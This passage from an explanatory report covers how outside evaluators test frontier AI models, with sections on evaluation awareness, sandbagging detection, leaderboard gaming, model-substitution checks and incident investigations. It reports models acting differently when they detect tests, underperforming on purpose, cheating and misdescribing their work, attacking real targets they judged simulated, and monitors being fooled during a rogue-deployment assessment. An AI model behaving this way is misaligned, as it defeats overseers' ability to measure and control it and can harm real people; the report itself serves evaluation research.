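A controlled interface does something similar remotely. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the evaluator sends in code that runs there. OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 was an early, limited example that let customers change the model's behavior without holding its weights. A more flexible design lets evaluators develop their tests on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one. But the company has to read and approve the code first, so it learns what the test is. Casper and colleagues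 also warn that some harmless-looking requests could let an evaluator reconstruct the weights, and in 2024 they considered designing a secure and flexible interface an unsolved problem.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could let a company prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed in 2025 still let the company see the whole test. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for very large models.

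Secure enclaves come closest to protecting both sides. These are sealed areas of a chip that can run a computation without showing its contents to the computer's owner. In 2024, Trask and colleagues demonstrated an evaluation inside an enclave that hid the model's weights from the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an early proof of concept. The setup could run only a benchmark and revealed the model's architecture, which many companies also want to keep secret.

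On this evidence, only visits and controlled interfaces are ready for routine use on frontier models, and with both, the evaluator must trust the company with its questions. A neutral intermediary trusted by both sides could hold their secrets without new technology, but someone would have to find one, and companies would have to give up some control.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a much easier measure, giving every version of a model a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then state exactly which version they tested, and customers could check whether they were using the same one. A dishonest company could still attach the tested version's identifier to a different model. Preventing that would take a cryptographic guarantee that the two versions match, which they think might be possible in the longer term.

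## When the model or its developer behaves differently under test

Even an evaluator that knows exactly which version of a model it tested can't assume that the model will behave the same way in use. The model may recognize the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and adjust its behavior. The developer may also prepare the model for the test, or submit a version that the public never gets. These problems need different remedies, such as more lifelike tests to make recognition harder and strict contracts against submitting special versions.

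### How recognition distorts a failure rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but it recognizes 90% of an evaluator's tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other 10% of tests can reveal a failure, so the evaluator will see a failure rate of about 0.1%. If p is the true failure rate and a is the share of tests the model recognizes, the test shows a rate of:

p(1 − a)

A clean result becomes weaker evidence too. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure normally put the true rate below about 0.3%. Here only about 100 of the 1,000 tests could have revealed anything, so the upper bound rises to about 3%. For n tests, it is:

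3/(n(1 − a))

The table assumes a true failure rate of 1% in its second and third columns.

| Share of tests recognized | Failure rate the test shows | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Upper bound after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% | 30% |

If the model recognizes 90% of tests, the evaluator would need 10,000 clean tests to bring the bound back down to 0.3%. Even that figure assumes the model is equally likely to recognize every test. Evaluators often build a test around an obvious opportunity to misbehave, and those tests may be the easiest to recognize. If the model recognizes every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, running more tests of the same kind won't help.

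The 90% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for any frontier model. An evaluator can at least publish the bound for several values of a, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

The easiest method is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) put this question to 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five versions of the question, which the researchers chose from a list of 20 because they worked well for that model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

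AUROC measures only how well Opus 4.6 ranks tests above real conversations. The share of tests it recognizes also depends on the threshold it uses to separate the two, so an AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that it recognizes 89% of tests and can't replace the 90% in the example.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when the researchers asked about the motivation behind an interaction, but more than 89% when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts. The choice of real conversations also matters, because every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models more lifelike than those by GPT or Gemini models.

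Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but they didn't test that assumption. The real conversations they used also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Reading the chain of thought gives a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason before answering mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but this isn't evidence that they are unaware of it.

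An evaluator with access to activations can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Apollo Research notes that in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the internal evidence showed unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model expressed awareness only 0.8% of the time. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases. But detecting that a model holds information doesn't show that the information affects its behavior.

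Anthropic's more recent measure is meant to capture that effect. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a second model scores whether awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This omission is serious because without the direction, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look too safe or too dangerous.

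### Why GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests less often

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model wrote in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5.

OpenAI acknowledges two possible explanations for why GPT-5.6 Sol mentions being tested less often. The model may be less aware of tests, in which case its good behavior in them is better evidence of how it will behave in use. Or it may recognize tests about as often but no longer write this down, in which case evaluators have lost a warning sign. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls the combination of frequent cheating and few mentions of testing unnerving, but describes the openness of the cheating as somewhat reassuring.

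OpenAI's own measurements give some reason to doubt the reassuring explanation that the new model had simply stopped thinking about tests. OpenAI measured metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly more of this than GPT-5.5. This doesn't contradict Apollo's result, because metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness and OpenAI used different tests. On some sets of tests, the metagaming that the model put into words also fell considerably during training, and OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay legible.

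The rate of awareness also varies with the test. Apollo's figure was 16%, but the AI Security Institute saw signs of awareness in 3.2% of runs when it watched for unprompted sabotage of safety research, and in 9% when it placed the model in the middle of sabotage that had already begun. An evaluator therefore has to measure awareness on its own tests. Probing the model's activations during Apollo's tests would have been the most direct way to choose between the two explanations.

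UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence, because models increasingly solve hard problems without it and are getting better at controlling what it shows.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed early signs that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it out and at controlling what they do write. Without writing out any reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told it to follow a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 1.3% of long chains of thought, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. These figures are still low, and in the summer of 2026, monitors that read the model's reasoning were much better at catching misbehavior than monitors that saw only its actions. Evaluators should keep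 asking for the chain of thought but give less weight than they did in 2025 to one that shows no misbehavior.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model's ability to recognize a test matters to evaluators mainly if it changes what the model does. The best way to check for such a change is to vary the model's awareness that it is being tested and keep the rest of the test the same.

In Apollo Research's experiment on o3, deleting the model's remarks about being in a test raised covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior became somewhat more common. These results are good evidence that test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. But altering a model's activations may affect more than its awareness, so part of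 the increase Anthropic found could be a side effect.

Other experiments found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Apollo Research argues that evaluators without deeper access should assume that models always know they are being tested and that this always affects the result. That assumption is prudent when the test is meant to rule out a catastrophe, but the evidence doesn't show that it is true of every model and test.

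Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

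A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about what Apollo was measuring. Good behavior in such a test is weak evidence, because the model might have behaved differently if it had guessed the purpose correctly.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple check that needs only black-box access. The test was a task with a tempting shortcut, and peralice ran it with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. For the older Fable 5.1 the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%.

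The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test changes nothing, but peralice's line also hints at what the test measures, which could explain the difference. peralice calls the work tentative and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks. A large change shows that the model responds to being told about a test, but no change is inconclusive because the model could have recognized the test both times.

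A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in the test is real. AISI investigated this after Mythos 5 attacked real people and organizations during the institute's cyber tests in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

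Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count a failure as important evidence of a problem when the model mentions a simulation. They are right, because the same excuse would have applied to the July attacks, whose targets were real. An evaluator who dismisses all such failures would discard the cases most like that incident.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can leave an evaluator without a useful conclusion. Apollo Research gave this as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6, according to a forum post in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were in a test. Publishing the result with that warning is more useful than withholding it, as long as people who quote the result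 also quote the warning.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

The worry in a capability test is that the model will hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. From the end of that year, Apollo Research also saw frontier models strategically underperform on capability tests.

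These experiments showed that models could sandbag, but not that they did so in ordinary tests. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI likewise wrote in its December 2025 trends report that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

That month AISI also published the auditing game in which auditors misjudged most of the models. AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Training restored the hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task could be enough. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which led to false alarms.

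Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and 65% after some extra training. It may have been hiding its ability (sandbagging), or it may have misunderstood the answer format until it saw an example. Evaluators can't tell which from the two scores, but they can still use training to find out what the model is able to do, which matters more for a decision about release than the reason for the 40%. They should report the higher score and not accuse the model of deception based on the gap alone.

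Real sandbagging could be harder to uncover than the kind in the game. The researchers locked their models' abilities behind a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may reveal their abilities more easily than a model that sandbagged for its own reasons. A real sandbagger might also not think of itself as underperforming on purpose, so a method that looks for signs of intent could miss it. However, the auditors didn't try several promising methods, including lie detectors that need only the model's answers.

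Apollo Research gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and the model's accuracy didn't drop. This is evidence against simple sandbagging in response to that incentive, but weaker evidence about other incentives or about tasks where underperformance is harder to notice than a wrong answer. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, so detecting it will become harder if that reasoning becomes less informative.

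### How developers prepare for tests

A developer can improve a score without improving the ability or behavior the test is meant to measure. If the questions are public, it can train the model on them or on close imitations. This needn't be dishonest, since a team whose model fails a safety test will naturally train it to do better and may use examples much like the test. The score is then no longer good evidence about situations the training didn't cover.

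Fable 5.2's results show how an outsider might notice a model behaving differently under test. On peralice's benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 exploited flaws that nobody had planted in a separate programming task, and it misdescribed its own solutions in some of its benchmark runs. The improvement on recognizable traps may therefore not extend to other kinds of dishonesty. The improvement could come from training on similar traps or from the model recognizing them, and the scores alone can't show which.

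Developers can also submit a different version of a model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public later ranked about 32nd. Meta had labeled the first version as experimental, but many readers thought its rank applied to the model they could download.

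The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was a customized model, and they updated their policies to require fairer and more reproducible comparisons. The new policies help with mislabeled versions, but a company can still test many versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. The paper called for a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. The operators disputed parts of its analysis.

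Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points above the true rating. A reader who sees only the highest rating cannot correct for this, so a developer should disclose how many variants it tested.

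Selective reporting affects safety results too. A company that runs 50 safety tests can describe the 40 favorable ones in its system card and omit the rest without publishing a false number. It can also describe a result too vaguely to be useful, which is close to cheema's complaint about Anthropic's awareness figures. The best protection is for the developer to list its planned tests before it has the results and then account for every one. Evaluators should do the same, because they too can be tempted to publish only their most striking findings.

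Testing a special version of a model can be legitimate, for example to measure its capabilities with the safeguards off. But the results can mislead readers who apply them to a different version. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having the developer confirm in writing how the tested version differs from the one on sale.

### Defenses and what they cost

Private test sets make it harder for a developer to train on the questions, but an evaluator that runs them on the developer's own servers has to keep replacing them.

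A model can recognize test questions even when they have been kept secret. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely mainly on surface features such as format. Larger ones, with close to 12 billion parameters, showed more reasoning about the situation and more signs of having memorized benchmarks. Frontier models are far larger still, so rewording a question or removing its multiple-choice layout probably won't stop them from recognizing it as a test.

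Unannounced tests make it difficult for a developer to prepare specially for them. Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can test it through an ordinary account without telling the developer. Before release, the developer has to provide access and so knows that a test is coming, but a contract can let the evaluator choose the tasks without announcing them. With an ordinary account, the safeguards stay on, the raw chain of thought is usually hidden, and the developer may close the account if the tests look like misuse. Testing through ordinary accounts therefore suits checks on safeguards and everyday behavior better than tests of dangerous abilities.

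More realistic tasks are the main defense against a model that recognizes tests, and OpenAI has tried one approach, which it calls deployment simulation, on a large scale. It takes past conversations from users who allow this, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and grades the result. OpenAI found "vanishingly low" metagaming in these conversations and much more in some of its ordinary tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks.

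To check the method, OpenAI used it on GPT-5.5, whose behavior in real use it already knew. The simulated rates of misaligned behavior typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, and those of disallowed content by a factor of 1.2. The method is also much more convincing because it produced findings that made a model look bad. In simulations of coding work by OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 tasks, a higher rate than GPT-5.5's. Monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size.

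Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked the simulated run 42% of the time, close to, but below, the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

An outside evaluator can't easily copy this, because the conversations belong to the company's users and contain private information. The evaluator could design the grading and have the company run it, or work on the company's premises, but either way it would have to trust the company's choice of conversations. Past conversations also don't show what people will do with the new model that they couldn't do with the old one. Since most conversations are harmless, a random sample will contain few of the situations in which a dangerous model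 would do the most damage.

Evaluators can make a dangerous scenario more realistic by adding working websites, plausible company records and people who reply to messages. This takes time, and the model may still find a detail that reveals it is being tested. Connecting the test to the real internet would remove many such clues, but AISI's July incident showed the risk of doing so. A simulated network with realistic contents and no outside connection is safer, though evaluators should measure how often models recognize it as a test and publish that figure with the result.

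## Checking the system people use, after release

An evaluator may spend a week or two testing one version of a model, but people use the product for months while its developer keeps changing it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model's name never changed, so researchers who had just tested GPT-4o couldn't know whether their results still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that many safety findings are attached to a label that can refer to different systems on different days.

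### Why a result ages

The most obvious reason a test result stops applying is that the developer releases new weights. METR assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a verdict on Mythos 5 was soon out of date. A developer can also keep the weights and change the filters, the standing instructions or the tools. For example, a model that could only describe an attack may be able to attempt one once it can run code.

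Users also share jailbreaks, write better scaffolds and spend more on computing after a model's release, so it can become more dangerous in practice even if its developer changes nothing. A finding that a model can't do something therefore becomes less reliable over time, though evidence that it can do something usually still holds. Evaluators with little time for retesting should start with the dangerous abilities they previously found a model lacked.

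A small fixed test can help evaluators notice when a full retest is due. For example, an evaluator might send the same 200 harmful requests every week to a model that normally refuses 98% of them. If a change cuts refusals to 90%, the expected number of harmful replies rises from 4 to 20, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. If refusals fall only to 97%, the expected number rises by just two, and the evaluator would probably miss the change.

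### Risks that begin before release

Testing around the release date comes too late for some risks, because a company may have used a model internally for months before a pre-release test begins. METR compares such testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can endanger people who never use it. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, or agents working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave them.

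METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, and secure the weights before training more powerful models. It still thinks pre-release testing is probably necessary, because such testing can prevent harm by outside users. But the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports METR's case for testing earlier. About 95% of the agents in that attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so no pre-release test would have covered them.

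In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tried to assess whole companies instead of single releases. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, then wrote the public report.

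The central question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of what their agents did. It assessed motive using incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents.

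METR had unusually direct evidence about opportunity. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to METR, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This is reassuring only while models have to write out their plans, and they increasingly don't have to.

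METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. A test of one model could hardly support that conclusion, because the conclusion depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model's ability.

The terms, however, let any company leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings were bad, the published report could have looked the same. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It also allowed redactions, and mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

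Company assessments also become outdated. METR published this one in May, two months after the assessment period ended, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Companies could reduce the information gap between assessments by reporting serious incidents and major changes in internal use as they occur.

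### Whether the served model is the tested one

Even on release day, an outsider can't easily confirm that the public is getting the model the evaluator tested. The developer might have changed it, or a company reselling access might have swapped it for a cheaper one. A reseller can also save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision.

OpenAI's API used to return a code, called a system fingerprint, that was supposed to identify the setup behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt and settings fixed. No name had a stable code. The steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o, produced 37 different codes, and one GPT-4.1 name produced 223. The code is therefore useless for confirming that a system has stayed the same. Nor does a new code show that OpenAI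 changed the weights, since a different server or software version might also change it. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated.

Evaluators can compare the replies themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service they want to check. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart the two sets are:

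E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, and so do two service replies, but a trusted reply and a service reply match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were identical, it would be close to zero. To test whether a 6 could arise by chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates.

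With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had used those weights, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two.

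A difference still doesn't prove cheating, because honest providers run the same weights in different software, which can be enough to trigger the test (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). Cai, Shi and colleagues also found that dishonest providers have easy ways to avoid detection. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantized model, the test caught the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

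Other methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | Replies only | A careless swap between model families | A hidden instruction can change the answer |
| Training a classifier on writing style | Thousands of replies from each model | A swap between unrelated models, with about 98% accuracy | About 50% accuracy on quantized copies, the same as guessing |
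| Rerunning a benchmark | Published scores and the same settings | A much weaker model | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on one benchmark and its quantized copy 77.8% |
| Comparing output probabilities | A trusted copy and a service that reveals probabilities | Even small changes to the weights | Providers can hide the probabilities, and different hardware changes them slightly |

A provider can defeat any of these methods if it recognizes the auditor's questions and sends them to the genuine model. Newer research tries to address partial swaps. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the service and ranks it against other replies, typically 100, from a local copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of requests a reseller diverts and evaluates it on 16 models.

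Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed frontier model, but evaluators can save replies from their pre-release test and compare them with replies from the released product. They should record the prompts, settings and active safeguards, since a filter switched on at release will also change the replies. The comparison can show that something changed, and the developer can explain what.

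Model swaps seem most common when access is resold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 papers, often because the official ones were expensive or unavailable in their region. The study tested 24 model endpoints from three of these services. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, while what the unofficial services sold under that name answered about 37% correctly.

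Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's fingerprint supports a suspicion but doesn't prove it. Their results don't cover the other 14 services. Still, a safety study that used such a service may have measured the wrong model. Some services scored as less harmful than the official model, and others scored as nearly twice as harmful.

### What signed records and trusted hardware would add

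Stronger evidence requires the developer's cooperation. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes combining such a commitment with random audits. The server would record the numbers behind each choice of token, about 1 KB per token, and send the user a code that commits it to that record. An auditor could later demand proof for a random sample of replies, so the provider would not know in advance which replies would be checked.

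Trusted hardware could provide proof of which model produced each reply. The model would run in a sealed part of the chip, which would sign a statement of the weights and software loaded there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. An outsider could use the log to check that the approved model and instructions were in place and that nobody had changed the reply afterward.

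Availability seems to be a larger obstacle to sealed computing than speed. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell sealed computing in general but don't provide it for requests to their main AI model services. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one chip with 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed mode cut its output by less than 3%, though users waited 16% longer for the first word. The slowdown could be larger for a frontier model spread over many chips.

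A signature also covers only what the hardware measured. If the signed statement includes the weights but leaves out a separate filter, the company can still change the filter unnoticed. Ristea and Mavroudis add that signatures offer no protection against a provider that controls the whole process of issuing them. Even a perfect signature would show only that the evaluator's findings are about the right system, not that they are correct.

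### The app and the API

The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. A consumer app usually adds instructions, web search and filters that the API leaves out, so a test through the API may not show what ordinary users see.

Suppose a tester uses the API to ask a chatbot 200 questions about where, when and how to vote, and 40 of the answers are wrong or outdated. The company could object that its app has safeguards that were inactive in the test. The tester can check this by asking the app the same questions on the same day. If about 40 answers are wrong there too, the objection fails. If only 10 are wrong, the first result greatly overstated the problem for app users.

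Publishing the app's and the API's answers side by side would let readers judge for themselves. The API results would matter even if the app did better, because other companies build products on the API and users of those products also ask about elections.

If the company says it has improved the answers, only a new test can confirm that. Voting information also changes during a campaign, so an answer can become wrong even if the model stays the same. For questions about voting, a short weekly test would be more useful than a long one before release.

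### Testing models without the developer's consent

Open-weight models avoid most of the identity problem, because evaluators can download the weights and run them on computers they control. The developer can't see the questions, close the account or change the model partway through. CAISI has assessed Chinese models this way. In April, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to check that a setup mistake wasn't making the model look weak.

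CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that weren't public. It combined the results using a method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities to a points scale, on which DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of correctly answering a question that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of getting right.

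CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against picking the unflattering ones. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the subject:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
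|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| Moving software between programming languages (private) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| Advanced science problems | 74% | 72% |
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% |

DeepSeek's results put V4 level with models including Opus 4.6. CAISI's figures agree with DeepSeek's on science and mathematics but not on the other three fields. Giving each field equal weight is reasonable, though someone who cares mostly about science would find a much smaller gap. AISI, which looked only at cyberattacks, put V4 four to seven months behind.

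CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only a subset of the challenges and limited agents to at most one million tokens, weighted by type. More capable models might have gained more from a larger budget. Outsiders can't rerun the private software test, which CAISI had not yet described in detail, so readers have to trust an agency whose supporters want it to help American companies win.

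CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 under pressure from its release date. They published their July assessment four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. The overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome 0 times out of 41. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks.

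CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A better result would have been little reassurance, because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, may be more resistant to jailbreaks than its Chinese open-weight rivals, but noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. The capability result matters more for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

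Congress's main complaint has been that CAISI publishes too little. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate their outputs. Other researchers can run these models themselves, so withholding results does less harm than it does for closed models. But few of them can afford the necessary chips, and fewer can compare their results with those of unreleased American models.

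Outsiders who test a closed product without permission also take a legal risk. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and testing safeguards requires such attempts. The company can close the tester's account and might sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take either step against researchers who test in good faith.

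Researchers need companies to promise not to suspend their accounts, as well as not to sue, because either can end a study. Companies could reasonably attach conditions, such as leaving real users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Without a clear promise, cautious researchers will tend to avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a company. Some researchers can't get an official account at all. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic doesn't sell to unsupported regions and that OpenAI may suspend people who use its API there, which pushes researchers in those regions toward resellers that may not be providing the real model.

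### Investigating an incident

Sometimes an incident is the first sign that a test missed something. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking skills. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes their findings and the terms they worked under. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

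OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the models' behavior. That was a fair question, but the answer could shift some of the blame from the model. The investigators found that the benchmark probably had contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat.

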